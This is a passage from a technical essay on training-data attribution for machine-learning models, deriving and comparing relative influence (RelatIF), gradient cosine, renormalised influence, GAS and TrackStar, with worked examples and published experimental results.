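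People also tend to prefer explanations that cover more events. In a study by Read and Marcus-Newhall that Miller describes, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred to explain all three symptoms by pregnancy rather than by three separate causes. One might similarly argue that an outlier that affects a thousand predictions explains more than an example that affects ten.

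The cases differ because pregnancy explains why each symptom is present rather than absent. The outlier in the digit example contributes to a prediction of 9 for one input and 7 for another, but doesn't explain why the two predictions differ. It does explain well why the model as a whole is slightly less likely to predict 4 than it would be with clean labels. A user who had noticed that pattern and asked about it should see the outlier.

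### Must every explanation be contrastive?

A critic could also reject the second premise outright by arguing that some people simply want to know what produced a prediction. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes one camp of philosophers who think all scientific explanation is contrastive and another who think none of it is. A compatibilist view treats the disagreement as one about language. Miller reports an intermediate position from Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them and plain questions when they are curious.

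However, the usual list of five examples does not fully answer a plain question. On Van Bouwel and Weber's account, answering it means tracing an uninterrupted chain of causes, which for a trained model would involve the whole training set. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, illustrates the general point with students who explain a late essay by starting from the Big Bang. Any short answer needs a rule for choosing among the causes. One possible rule is to choose by size of effect, which favours outliers, but the user has to know that this rule was used.

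### Leaving the outlier out can mislead too

An outlier may have changed the prediction more than any other training example. When Barshan and colleagues retrained their digit classifier, removing the example ranked first by influence changed the test loss, on average, at least as much as removing the one ranked first by their corrected measure. A user who sees only the corrected ranking might conclude that the prediction depends on clean, typical images and that the training data are sound.

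Leaving out a cause is not in itself dishonest, since people almost never list every cause of an event. Whether it misleads depends on what the listener already assumes. People who are told that a spark caused a fire still assume there was oxygen. Users have no such background knowledge about the training set, so they could well infer from a row of clean images that there were no mislabelled ones. A caption can prevent this mistake by stating that the list shows examples with a specific effect on this prediction and leaves out those that affect many predictions. A caption on the raw list could also prevent the opposite mistake by stating that some of the examples would appear for many other inputs.

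This makes the fourth premise depend partly on the design of the display. The premise is also a psychological claim that Barshan and colleagues did not test, though they suggest that a large user study could show the strengths and weaknesses of their method. One example is unlikely to cause both harms in the same user at once, because the user must accept the outlier as a reason to be misled by it, but must notice that something is wrong with it to lose trust. Someone who sees only one explanation cannot notice that the same outlier appears in others.

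If bad labels have damaged the model, a user who sees one is right to trust the model less. But a global outlier appears beside sound and unsound predictions alike, so it gives no reason to trust one prediction less than another. Hammoudeh and Lowd distinguish the question of which training examples caused a prediction from the question of whether the training data support it well. An outlier at the top of the list of influential examples may help answer the first question, but it is little help with the second.

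Convincing examples also carry a risk. Miller points out that the person giving an explanation may want to win trust while the person receiving it wants to understand, and that a less likely explanation can be more persuasive. Training images that closely resemble the test input are persuasive, so a designer who chose a correction only because its examples looked convincing could lead users to trust predictions that do not deserve it.

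### The user's question and the developer's question

Lipton borrows an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré to show how one event can need two explanations. A farmer in India may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization cites the government's failure to store enough food. Both are causes, but the farmer is comparing this year with other years, while the official is comparing India with other countries that had a drought but no famine.

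End users and developers can differ in the same way. An end user compares this input with others, or this label with the one they expected. A developer cleaning the data compares the current model with the one that better data would produce, so mislabelled and unusual examples are the right ones to show them. Bhatt and colleagues concluded from the insurance case that influence functions might be better for detecting outliers than for explaining predictions to end users. They also found that the main users of explanations were engineers checking or debugging their own models. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) lists finding mislabelled or poisoned data as one of the main uses of attribution.

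The interviews by Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues partly fit this division. The doctor wanted to see training cases similar to the patient's, to judge how much to trust the model, while developers mentioned mislabelled images and examples from outside the usual range of the data. But in the fuller account of the same interviews, Nguyen and colleagues report that two of the developers were interested in similar examples and one of the people interested in faulty data was an end user.

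This makes sense, because developers also investigate single errors. Lipton describes a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of the causes of the smoke would not help the owner much, because many of them also keep the engine running, and removing one might stop the car. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. A developer with one misclassified image is in a similar position. A training example that affects thousands of predictions may be helping many of them, so deleting it to correct one error could cause others.

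Nguyen and colleagues then surveyed 31 people with experience of developing models. Each investigated a misclassification in an imaginary bird-recognition app and another in a credit-scoring app. They could rank training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them more weight, and could view between one and ten examples. Participants showed no significant preference among the three kinds of change, and their choices depended on what they suspected had gone wrong. They significantly preferred to see ten examples.

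Barshan and colleagues accept that no single ranking suits everyone. They call the requirements for such explanations "case specific" and say that a data scientist whose data set contains spurious examples may want to see both the raw and the corrected lists. A list of ten has room for both kinds of example, but they need separate headings because they help answer different questions.

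## Relative influence: definition, derivation and first results

Influence ranks training examples by how much the loss on a test input changes when each example's weight changes by the same small amount. Outliers rank high partly because changing their weight moves the whole model further. Barshan and colleagues correct for this with relative influence (RelatIF), which adjusts the size of each weight change so that all of them have the same small effect on the model as a whole. The top-ranked example is then the one whose weight change affects the loss on the test input most.

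Relative influence requires a measure of how much the whole model has changed, and Barshan and colleagues propose two. θ-RelatIF uses the distance the parameters (θ) move, and ℓ-RelatIF uses the typical change in the model's losses (ℓ).

### Limiting the movement of the parameters

Suppose training example i gets an extra weight ε, which can be positive or negative. The parameters then move by −εH⁻¹g_i, and the loss on the test input changes by −ε times the influence. θ-RelatIF looks for the example and the weight that change the test loss most, subject to the limit

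|ε H⁻¹ g_i| ≤ δ

where δ is small and the same for every example.

For any one example, the parameter movement and the change in test loss both grow in proportion to ε. The best choice is therefore to use the whole allowance, which means setting |ε| = δ / |H⁻¹g_i|. The size of the change in test loss is then

δ × |g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i| / |H⁻¹ g_i|

The factor δ is the same for every example, so it does not affect the ranking. Dropping it and keeping the sign of the influence gives

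θ-RelatIF = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i / |H⁻¹ g_i|

The score is the effect on the test input per unit of parameter movement. Doubling the length of a training gradient doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the score stays the same. In the earlier two-parameter model with an outlier, this is enough to rank the matching ordinary example first for each test input.

The weights RelatIF compares can differ greatly. In the earlier logistic-regression example, the badly fitted image's gradient was ninety times as long as the well-fitted one's. If the two gradients point the same way, the well-fitted image receives ninety times as much extra weight. A RelatIF score therefore doesn't predict the effect of deleting an example, because deleting either image removes the same amount of weight.

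### Limiting the change in the losses

The distance the parameters move is an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. Where the training loss is nearly flat, the parameters can move far while the predictions barely change. ℓ-RelatIF avoids this problem by limiting the change in the losses instead.

When example i gets an extra weight ε, the loss on another labelled input z, with gradient g_z, changes by −ε g_zᵀH⁻¹g_i. ℓ-RelatIF averages over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. A plain average of the changes would be useless, because for labels drawn this way the rises and falls cancel to first order, whichever training example caused them. Barshan and colleagues therefore limit the average of the squared changes:

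average of (ε g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_i)² ≤ δ²

Only g_z varies from one input to the next, so everything else can move outside the average:

ε² g_iᵀ H⁻¹ [average of g_z g_zᵀ] H⁻¹ g_i ≤ δ²

The matrix in brackets is the Fisher matrix, which can stand in for the Hessian. If the two are equal, the Fisher matrix cancels one of the two inverses, and the left side becomes ε² g_iᵀH⁻¹g_i. This is ε² times the example's self-influence. The largest allowed weight is δ divided by the square root of self-influence, which gives

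ℓ-RelatIF = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i / √(g_iᵀ H⁻¹ g_i)

Self-influence is defined as an example's influence on its own loss. Under these assumptions, it also equals the example's mean squared influence across the model's inputs, so it can serve as a measure of global effect.

However, it is a rough measure. An example with an influence of 1 on every input has a mean square influence of 1, and so does an example with an influence of 10 on one input in a hundred and none on the rest. ℓ-RelatIF divides both by the same number, although only the first affects the whole model.

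Barshan and colleagues also describe the limit on the losses as a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their appendix omits the derivation, but it follows from a known result, proved in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026), that a small parameter movement v changes the predicted distribution by a KL divergence of about ½vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher matrix. Setting v = −εH⁻¹g_i makes this expression half the mean squared change in loss, so limiting either quantity limits the other.

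A small example shows both the cancellation and the factor of one half. Suppose a model gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, and a reweighting shifts these to 0.51 and 0.49. The loss falls by 0.0198 if the label is the first class and rises by 0.0202 if it is the second. These changes nearly cancel, so their average is only 0.0002. Their mean square is 0.0004, and the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is half that, 0.0002.

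If the Fisher matrix stands in for the Hessian and λ is the damping constant, the damped self-influence in the denominator of ℓ-RelatIF is the mean squared change in loss plus λ times the squared distance that the parameters move, both for a unit of extra weight. Damped ℓ-RelatIF therefore also limits parameter movement to some extent, and more so as λ grows. With very heavy damping, ℓ-RelatIF and θ-RelatIF both give almost the same ranking as the gradient cosine. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* derives this result for θ-RelatIF.

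### Both scores as cosines

Both versions are cosines multiplied by a length that depends only on the test input:

θ-RelatIF = |g_test| × cos(g_test, H⁻¹g_i)

ℓ-RelatIF = |φ_test| × cos(φ_test, φ_i)

Here φ = H^(−1/2)g is the scaled gradient from the earlier decomposition of influence. The length multiplying the cosine is constant for a given test input, so each version ranks training examples by its cosine. θ-RelatIF uses the cosine between the test gradient and the parameter change that the training example causes. ℓ-RelatIF uses the cosine between the scaled gradients of the two examples, which treats them symmetrically.

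The ℓ-RelatIF cosine can also be interpreted as a correlation between the losses on two examples. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by sampling many parameter settings and measuring the covariance of the two losses across them. Examples whose loss varies a lot can dominate, so the paper converts the covariances to correlations.

The correlation is linked to ℓ-RelatIF if the sampled settings follow a bell-shaped distribution around the trained parameters, with covariance proportional to H⁻¹, and the losses are roughly linear over that range. The covariance of the two losses is then proportional to g_testᵀH⁻¹g_i, and the variance of each loss is proportional to that example's self-influence. The correlation is therefore the cosine between φ_test and φ_i. Under these assumptions, a training example has a high ℓ-RelatIF score if its loss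 rises and falls with the test input's loss as the parameters vary, regardless of how widely its own loss varies.

### Where the two versions disagree

Suppose a model has two parameters and H⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. The curvature is then 1 along the first parameter and 0.25 along the second. The test input has gradient (1, 0.6), and two training examples, P and Q, each have a gradient along one parameter.

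| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Parameter movement H⁻¹g | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Length of the movement | 2 | 4 |
| Square root of self-influence | 2 | 2 |
| Influence on the test input | 2 | 2.4 |
| θ-RelatIF | 1 | 0.6 |
| ℓ-RelatIF | 1 | 1.2 |

Influence ranks Q first. θ-RelatIF ranks P first, because giving Q the same extra weight as P moves the parameters twice as far. But Q moves them along the flatter direction, where a step of 4 changes the model's losses only as much as a step of 2 along the first parameter. The two examples therefore have equal self-influence, so ℓ-RelatIF ranks Q first, as influence does.

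The units of the parameters also affect θ-RelatIF. An engineer could store the second parameter at half its value and have the model double it before use. The predictions would stay the same, but gradients with respect to the second parameter would double. Q's gradient would become (0, 2) and the test gradient (1, 1.2), while the curvature would rise from 0.25 to 1. Q's θ-RelatIF score would then be 2.4 / 2 = 1.2 and P's would still be 1, so the ranking would reverse.

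The ℓ-RelatIF scores stay at 1 and 1.2 because they depend on the model's behaviour, not on how its parameters are written. This is a general property of the Fisher matrix. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) explains that the matrix defines a distance between nearby parameter settings, equal to the square root of twice the KL divergence between their distributions. Rewriting the parameters changes neither the distributions nor this distance. Damping weakens this advantage because it adds the same λ to every parameter's curvature, regardless of the parameter's units.

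The problem can arise in real networks, many of which use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If we multiply such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network's predictions stay the same, but the θ-RelatIF ranking can change.

The versions also differ in how they treat a copy of the test input. If the training set contains the test input labelled with the predicted class, the copy's scaled gradient equals φ_test. The cosine between them is 1, so no example can have a higher ℓ-RelatIF score. θ-RelatIF does not guarantee this. In the model above, the copy has an influence of 2.44 and moves the parameters by (1, 2.4), a distance of 2.6. Its θ-RelatIF score is 2.44/2.6 ≈ 0.94, so P ranks above the copy.

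These points favour ℓ-RelatIF when the Fisher matrix is a good substitute for the Hessian. θ-RelatIF does not need that substitution, since its denominator is the distance the parameters would move according to the influence function. Both versions divide by a positive number, which preserves the sign of each score, so a training example that harms a prediction according to raw influence also harms it according to RelatIF.

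### The cost of the denominators

RelatIF gives up one of the main computational shortcuts of influence functions, which is needing only one solve per test input. A solve multiplies a gradient by the inverse Hessian without writing out the Hessian, and it is the step that takes the most compute. Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹g_test once and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example, which takes little compute by comparison. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* also uses one solve per query, followed by a dot product with the gradient of each candidate training sequence.

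Both denominators of RelatIF depend on H⁻¹g_i, which is different for every training example. CIFAR-10 therefore requires 50,000 solves before the first explanation. With n training examples and p parameters, Koh and Liang's iterative solver takes roughly np operations per solve to reach good accuracy, so computing all the denominators takes roughly n²p operations. The denominators don't depend on the test input, so a developer can compute them once, store one number per training example, and reuse them for every explanation.

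Hammoudeh and Lowd call this RelatIF's biggest limitation. They add that solves are often highly inaccurate in deep networks. If the estimate in the denominator for one training example is half its true value, that example's score doubles on every test input. The correction can then make that example rank high for unrelated inputs, which is the problem it was meant to fix.

According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, Barshan and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using very small neural networks or only the final layer of a large one. The network that misclassified the red truck has 24,234 parameters, so its full Hessian has about 587 million entries, which a computer can still store. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* cites evidence that influence estimates from a single layer, such as the final one, can differ from those for the whole network.

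Later methods speed up each solve by approximating the Hessian in a form that is easy to invert. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (2022) describes running an iterative solver separately for each training example as "intolerable" on real data sets. It computes self-influence with K-FAC instead, which approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller matrices. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* keeps only the few directions in which the curvature is largest, so applying the inverse takes one division per direction.

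### The experiments of 2020

Barshan and colleagues tested whether RelatIF reduces the repetition that makes raw influence unhelpful. They used two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). For each dataset, they found the top-ranked training image for each of 10,000 test images, then counted how many different training images appeared. Each RelatIF row gives two figures, one for each version of the method.

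| Data set and ranking | Different training images ranked first | Average number of test images for each |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, influence | 2,704 | 3.7 |
| MNIST, RelatIF | 8,582 and 8,776 | 1.17 and 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10, influence | 2,279 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10, RelatIF | 8,264 and 8,336 | 1.21 and 1.20 |

Under influence, each top-ranked image was the top example for about four test images on average, while under RelatIF most were the top example for only one. The average for influence probably understates how often some images were reused, because it does not show how uneven the reuse was. A count of 2,279 top-ranked images could mean that each was the top example for four or five test images, or that one was the top example for 7,722 and the others for one each.

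A high count shows that the explanations differ from one another, but not that they are relevant. Picking one of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random for each test image would yield about 9,060 different images, more than either version of RelatIF does. The count therefore has to be paired with evidence that the chosen images matter to the predictions.

Part of that evidence is how well the model fits the chosen examples. The model tended to give a low probability to the labels of the images ranked first by influence, and it usually fitted RelatIF's top images better. This is consistent with the derivation, because dividing by a measure of global effect removes the advantage that a bad fit gives. The result shows that the correction works as designed, but not that well-fitted images explain a prediction better.

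The retraining test on logistic regression is more directly relevant to the predictions. For each of 100 MNIST digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training example and retrained the model.

| Ranking used to choose the removed example | Average change in test loss | Average change in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| RelatIF, two versions | 0.0084 and 0.0086 | 0.004 |

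The examples chosen by RelatIF had about 80% of the effect on the test loss with about a tenth of the effect on the parameters. They are therefore real but small causes of this model's predictions, and randomly chosen training images would be unlikely to have such an effect. Even the larger effect, a rise of 0.0106 in the loss, would only lower a label's probability from 0.9 to about 0.89.

Dividing the average change in test loss by the average change in parameters gives about 0.27 for influence and more than 2 for RelatIF. Because θ-RelatIF chooses examples to maximise the predicted value of this ratio, the large gap mainly confirms that the influence function's predictions are accurate when someone retrains a logistic regression, where its assumptions are close to true. A few very small denominators can dominate an average of ratios, so it can also behave differently from a ratio of averages.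 The ratios that Barshan and colleagues report in an appendix differ by less than one standard error, so they add little support for a ranking of the methods.

Barshan and colleagues did not repeat the retraining for a neural network. The test would be harder there, because chance differences between training runs could easily hide an effect of this size. So although RelatIF greatly reduced repetition on CIFAR-10, they did not show that removing its examples would change that network's predictions.

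The paper also presents individual explanations, such as the row of red cars for the misclassified truck. Another example uses surnames instead of images, which is possible because the method needs only a loss and its gradients. From such cases, Barshan and colleagues conclude that RelatIF's examples are "more intuitive" than those chosen by influence. This is their own judgement, which they did not test with users. It is reasonable for the red cars and the red truck, but a few cases cannot show how often the lists would make sense to other people, or whether seeing them would help people understand the model better.

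A search for the training images most similar to the test image might also return red cars, without using gradients. Barshan and colleagues consider this alternative by examining how much RelatIF's choices overlap with the test input's nearest neighbours. Some overlap is likely in simple models. For a linear classifier with a curvature of 1 in every direction, both versions of RelatIF rank images by the gradient cosine, which depends partly on the cosine between the inputs. Among training images with the same pattern of errors, those with the highest cosine with the test input rank first.

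RelatIF and nearest-neighbour search give different results when labels or curvature matter. A near-copy of the test image with a different label is a very close neighbour, but it can harm the prediction, in which case RelatIF gives it a negative score. The same holds for the training 7s that Koh and Liang found harmful to a test image of a 7. A nearest-neighbour search could show such an image as support for the prediction, although training on it pushed the model away from that prediction.

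This also limits what the amount of overlap can show. If the overlap is high, a search that needs less computation would give much the same explanation. If it is low, RelatIF may have found relationships that the model learned but that are not visible in the pixels, or it may have chosen less relevant images. Only a test of the model's behaviour can distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Use in larger models

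*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) applied the correction to models far larger than those of 2020. The paper introduced LoGra, a method that compresses each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers and stores the result. Choe, Ahn and colleagues used LoGra to search a billion tokens of web text for passages that influenced the outputs of three language models, the largest being Llama3-8B-Instruct, with eight billion parameters. Raw influence often returned outliers with large gradients, so they used ℓ-RelatIF instead.

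Compression also removes much of the computation needed for the denominators, because each passage's self-influence takes only a small calculation once the short gradients are on disk. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes, but the researchers estimated that an earlier method without compression would need 11,300 hours on a high-end graphics processor to score the same text for 256 queries. LoGra compared pairs of queries and training passages almost 6,500 times as fast as that method.

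In one case from Choe and colleagues, Llama3 had written about a product for manipulating dreams, and the top-ranked passage was a scientific article about inducing lucid dreams. But in other cases, most often with the smaller model Pythia-1.4B, the top passage had no visible connection to the output. They suggest that the output may have been too incoherent for its gradient to carry useful information, that the billion tokens may have contained nothing similar, or that the passage may have helped in a way people cannot perceive. Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy, and dividing by self-influence addresses none of them.

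*Targeted Fine-Tuning of DNN-Based Receivers via Influence Functions* (2025) uses relative influence for neural networks that recover transmitted data from a received signal. It restates both versions and suggests that the division makes scores easier to compare across models or data sets. This is doubtful for θ-RelatIF, because its scores depend on the units of the parameters, which may differ between models. ℓ-RelatIF scores do not have that problem, but they still depend on the test input through |φ_test|. Comparing them across inputs would require dividing by |φ_test| as well, which leaves only the cosine.

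In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and used influence functions to look for the training sentences behind particular facts and points of grammar. Before comparing gradients, they adjusted them for curvature and scaled them to the same length, so that outliers with long gradients would not dominate. They took this step from the work that introduced TrackStar, one of the influence methods they compared. If the adjustment divides the curvature evenly between the two gradients being compared, the result ranks training sentences in the same order as ℓ-RelatIF.

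## Other ways to correct for global influence

RelatIF needs a separate solve for every training example. Most later corrections instead divide by something easier to compute, such as the length of the gradient. Influence methods already compute the gradients, so measuring their lengths takes almost no extra work.

### Gradient cosine and heavy damping

The gradient cosine leaves out curvature altogether:

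gradient cosine = (g_test · g_i) / (|g_test| |g_i|)

Positive scores again mark helpful examples. As with ℓ-RelatIF, no example can outrank a copy of the test input that has the predicted label.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* takes the measure from 2019 work by Charpiat and colleagues, who began by asking how the test loss changes when the parameters are adjusted just enough to lower a training example's own loss by a small amount ε. The shortest such adjustment is −ε g_i/|g_i|², and it changes the test loss by −ε (g_test · g_i)/|g_i|². A score based on this change divides by the squared length of the training gradient, which overcorrects, because doubling the length halves the score.

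In the earlier two-parameter model with an outlier, a well-fitted example with gradient (0.1, 0.1) would score 5.5 on test input A. The ordinary example that matches A would score only 0.5, although its gradient points in exactly the same direction as A's. The cosine divides by the length once, so a gradient's length does not affect the score.

RelatIF turns into the gradient cosine when the damping constant λ is large. If λ is much greater than the largest curvature, the differences between directions hardly matter, and the damped inverse Hessian is close to the identity matrix divided by λ. The two versions of RelatIF become

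θ-RelatIF ≈ (g_test · g_i / λ) / (|g_i| / λ) = g_test · g_i / |g_i|

ℓ-RelatIF ≈ (g_test · g_i / λ) / (|g_i| / √λ) = (1/√λ) × g_test · g_i / |g_i|

Each is the gradient cosine times a number that is the same for every training example, so all three rankings agree.

Even a small λ can change the ranking. In the earlier comparison of examples P and Q, the curvatures were 1 and 0.25, and undamped ℓ-RelatIF ranked Q first by 1.2 to 1. The order flips at a λ of about 0.17, which is smaller than either curvature. At λ = 0.75, P ranks first by 0.76 to 0.60. The gradient cosine also ranks P first, by 0.86 to 0.51. A developer who adds damping only to keep the calculation stable may therefore end up with a ranking close to the gradient cosine's.

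Dropping the curvature gives the most weight to directions with high curvature, which tend to be directions that many training gradients share. Choe and colleagues work out how damping affects each direction separately. They rescale the gradients so that a typical component has about the same size in every direction. A direction with curvature h then contributes to influence with weight h/(h + λ). This weight is 1 in every direction without damping, but roughly h/λ under heavy damping, which has nearly the same effect as dropping the curvature.

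The gradient cosine therefore removes the advantage of examples with long gradients, but examples whose gradients point in a widely shared direction keep theirs. This fits the earlier results from music models, where switching to the cosine barely changed the global share of the scores.

*Training Feature Attribution* nevertheless recommends the cosine for large networks, arguing that their Hessians take a lot of computation and are dominated by noise. It shows the ten training images ranked highest for one test image by the cosine and by the influence function. The cosine's top images look like the test image, while many of the influence function's look like outliers. But the cosine both corrects for gradient length and leaves out curvature, so this comparison cannot show that leaving out curvature helped. A comparison with ℓ-RelatIF would have separated the two effects.

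The paper also reports a more direct test on CIFAR-10. For each of 50 test images, the researchers chose the 20 held-out images with the highest gradient cosine and took one training step on each. The test loss fell by 0.22 on average, so the chosen images do help the predictions. However, the researchers did not repeat the test with images chosen at random or by raw influence.

### Renormalised influence and GAS

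Hammoudeh and Lowd apply the same idea to any influence estimator that uses gradients. Their renormalised influence replaces each gradient g in the estimator's formula with the unit vector g/|g|, which removes the low-loss penalty. For the influence function, this gives

renormalised influence = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i / |g_i|

They leave out the length of the test gradient because it does not affect the ranking.

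This formula resembles θ-RelatIF, but it divides by the strength of the example's pull on the parameters, |g_i|, instead of the distance the parameters move, |H⁻¹g_i|. The difference matters for gradients along flat directions, such as Q's, where the same pull moves the parameters four times as far. θ-RelatIF corrects for this extra movement and gives Q a score of 0.6, whereas renormalised influence does not and gives it 2.4. Both methods give P a score of 1.

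In return, it needs only one solve per test input, a shortcut that RelatIF cannot use. The score equals |H⁻¹g_test| times the cosine between H⁻¹g_test and g_i, so the same H⁻¹g_test can be used for every training gradient g_i.

For TracIn, the method that adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints, renormalisation gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

GAS = sum over checkpoints of η × cos(g_test, g_i)

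where η is the step size and both gradients come from the checkpoint in question. Here the length of the test gradient does affect the ranking, because it changes during training. It tends to be large early on and at checkpoints where the model does not yet predict the final label.

Suppose two checkpoints have equal step sizes, and the test gradient has length 10 at the first and 0.1 at the second. The gradient of training example X has a cosine similarity with the test gradient of 0.2 at the first checkpoint and 0.9 at the second, while Y's has 0.5 and 0.1. If all the training gradients have length 1, TracIn gives X a score of 2.09 and Y a score of 5.01, almost entirely from the first checkpoint. GAS divides by the test gradient's length, which keeps one checkpoint from deciding the whole ranking. It gives X a score of 1.1 and Y a score of 0.6, so X ranks first.

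Renormalisation does not remove all effects of vector length. The representer point method, which considers only a network's final layer, multiplies the slope of the training loss by the dot product of the training and test inputs' features. Hammoudeh and Lowd renormalise this by replacing the slope with its sign, but they keep the dot product. A training image with unusually large feature values can therefore still rank high for many inputs.

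Gradient lengths also differ between layers. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's image classifiers, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient norm. Dividing the whole gradient by its length leaves this imbalance in place. Their layerwise version divides each layer's part of the gradient by the length of that part, so that an example's effect through the middle layers also counts.

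### Finding 150 digits among 10,000 photographs

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested renormalisation on a case where the responsible training examples were known. The training set contained 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane". Networks trained on the photographs alone classified MNIST digits almost at random. Networks also trained on the zeros always classified new handwritten zeros as airplanes, so the 150 images determined that prediction.

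The researchers trained 30 networks from different random starting points. For each network, they picked a new handwritten zero as the test input and checked how high each method ranked the 150 planted images. They measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all the planted images rank above all the photographs and about 0.015 if the ranking is random.

None of the standard estimators consistently put planted zeros in the top five. The influence function's top-ranked images were frogs, which have the opposite label. All renormalised estimators consistently filled the top five with MNIST images, and renormalisation increased the area up to 25-fold. GAS did best by a wide margin.

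The planted zeros ranked low under the standard methods because the networks learned them quickly and fitted them very well, often with losses several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the photographs. TracIn performed better than the influence function because it includes earlier checkpoints, and the zeros still had a high loss at some of them.

The timing of the checkpoints also mattered. During the third pass through the data, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude. The original form of TracIn counts an example only at the steps that used it, so two identical zeros could get very different scores. The version that scores every example at every checkpoint avoids this and did much better.

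Hammoudeh and Lowd designed the task to be unrealistically easy. The planted zeros were the only handwritten digits in the training set, so a method could succeed by finding images that resemble the test input. Tailor and colleagues ran a similar test in which 50 training images from each class carried a small planted pattern and a changed label. Ranking training images by the similarity of their internal network features to those of the test image put 98.5% of the relevant images in the top 50, compared with 5.8% for an influence function with approximate curvature. These tests show that raw influence can miss a group of well-fitted examples, but they do not show that renormalised gradients are better than a similarity search.

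### Removing ordinary training data

Hammoudeh and Lowd ran a second experiment on data with no planted images. They trained a network on eight CIFAR-10 classes, then fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. They chose test images that the fine-tuned networks misclassified 10% to 20% of the time, so that removing a small part of the data could have a visible effect. For each method, they removed the top-ranked share of the training set, trained 20 new networks on the rest and counted how many misclassified the test image.

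Across five pairs of classes, removing the examples chosen by influence functions or TracIn caused more errors than removing random ones. The renormalised version of each method did at least as well as the original, whatever share of the data was removed. The layerwise versions did best overall, although plain GAS did slightly better when the researchers removed a large share. Renormalised influence functions performed about as well as GAS until about 5% of the data was removed, but stopped improving beyond 10%.

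This result seems to conflict with the retraining test by Barshan and colleagues, in which removing the example ranked first by raw influence changed the loss at least as much as removing RelatIF's choice. But removing one example at a time favours outliers over groups of near-copies, which normalised rankings place higher. So the ranking that better identifies the causes of a prediction depends partly on whether examples are removed one at a time or together.

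### Language models: TrackStar and LoGra

Long gradients are an even greater problem in language models, because the gradient of a passage is usually the sum of the gradients of its tokens. A long passage can therefore have a long gradient even if the model fits each token well. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) addresses this with a method called TrackStar. The paper applies TrackStar to a model with eight billion parameters and searches its entire training set of web text, which contains 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens.

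TrackStar first converts each gradient g into a shorter vector G, then takes the cosine:

G = R^(−1/2) P (g / √V)

score = (G_test · G_i) / (|G_test| |G_i|)

V contains the typical squared gradient for each parameter, which the optimiser already estimated during training. Dividing by √V keeps a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. The random matrix P compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. R is the average outer product of each compressed gradient with itself and serves as an approximate Hessian. Finally, dividing by the two lengths removes the remaining advantage of long gradients.

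Chang and colleagues state that this last step is equivalent to ℓ-RelatIF. If R is a good substitute for the Hessian, G corresponds to the scaled gradient φ. The score is then the cosine between φ_test and φ_i, which ranks training examples in the same order as ℓ-RelatIF.

#### Removing the question template

Dividing by gradient length was not enough. The 5,415 test questions asked about facts in fixed wording, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and training passages that mostly imitated this wording ranked high for many questions. These passages affected many predictions because their gradients shared a direction with those of all the questions, not because the gradients were long.

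TrackStar reduces this effect by estimating R from a mixture of gradients:

R = m R_questions + (1 − m) R_training

Multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks directions that many questions share, because those directions have large values in R_questions. Chang and colleagues chose the mixing weight m so that the multiplication would shrink roughly the top 1,000 of the 65,536 components. They used 0.90 for a search of Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for the web text.

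In the earlier three-parameter example, the two test inputs had gradients (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and the gradient cosine ranked the training example with gradient (1, 0, 0) first for both. The average squared test gradient is 9 for the first parameter and 0.5 for each of the others. If we ignore interactions between parameters, the correction divides the first entry of every gradient by 3 and the others by about 0.71. That training example's cosine with each test input then falls from 0.95 to 0.58, while the matching example's cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.88, so each test input now has a different top-ranked example.

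This correction explicitly compares inputs, ranking a passage high if it affects this question more than the other questions in the set. The passage's rank could change with a different set of questions, and someone who asks only one question has no set to compare against.

#### Testing each correction

Chang and colleagues switched the corrections on and off and measured three things. The first was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first text that states the fact. The second was how often such a text appeared in the top ten. The third was the average rise in the probability of the correct answer after they trained the model for one more step on each of the top ten texts.

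| Texts searched | Corrections | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in top ten | Rise in answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | None | 0.064 | 11.4% | 0.35% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Unit length | 0.266 | 35.8% | 0.65% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Unit length and R from training data | 0.290 | 39.9% | 0.85% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Unit length and V | 0.300 | 41.3% | 0.71% |
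| Wikipedia sentences | Unit length, V and R from training data | 0.295 | 40.6% | 0.87% |
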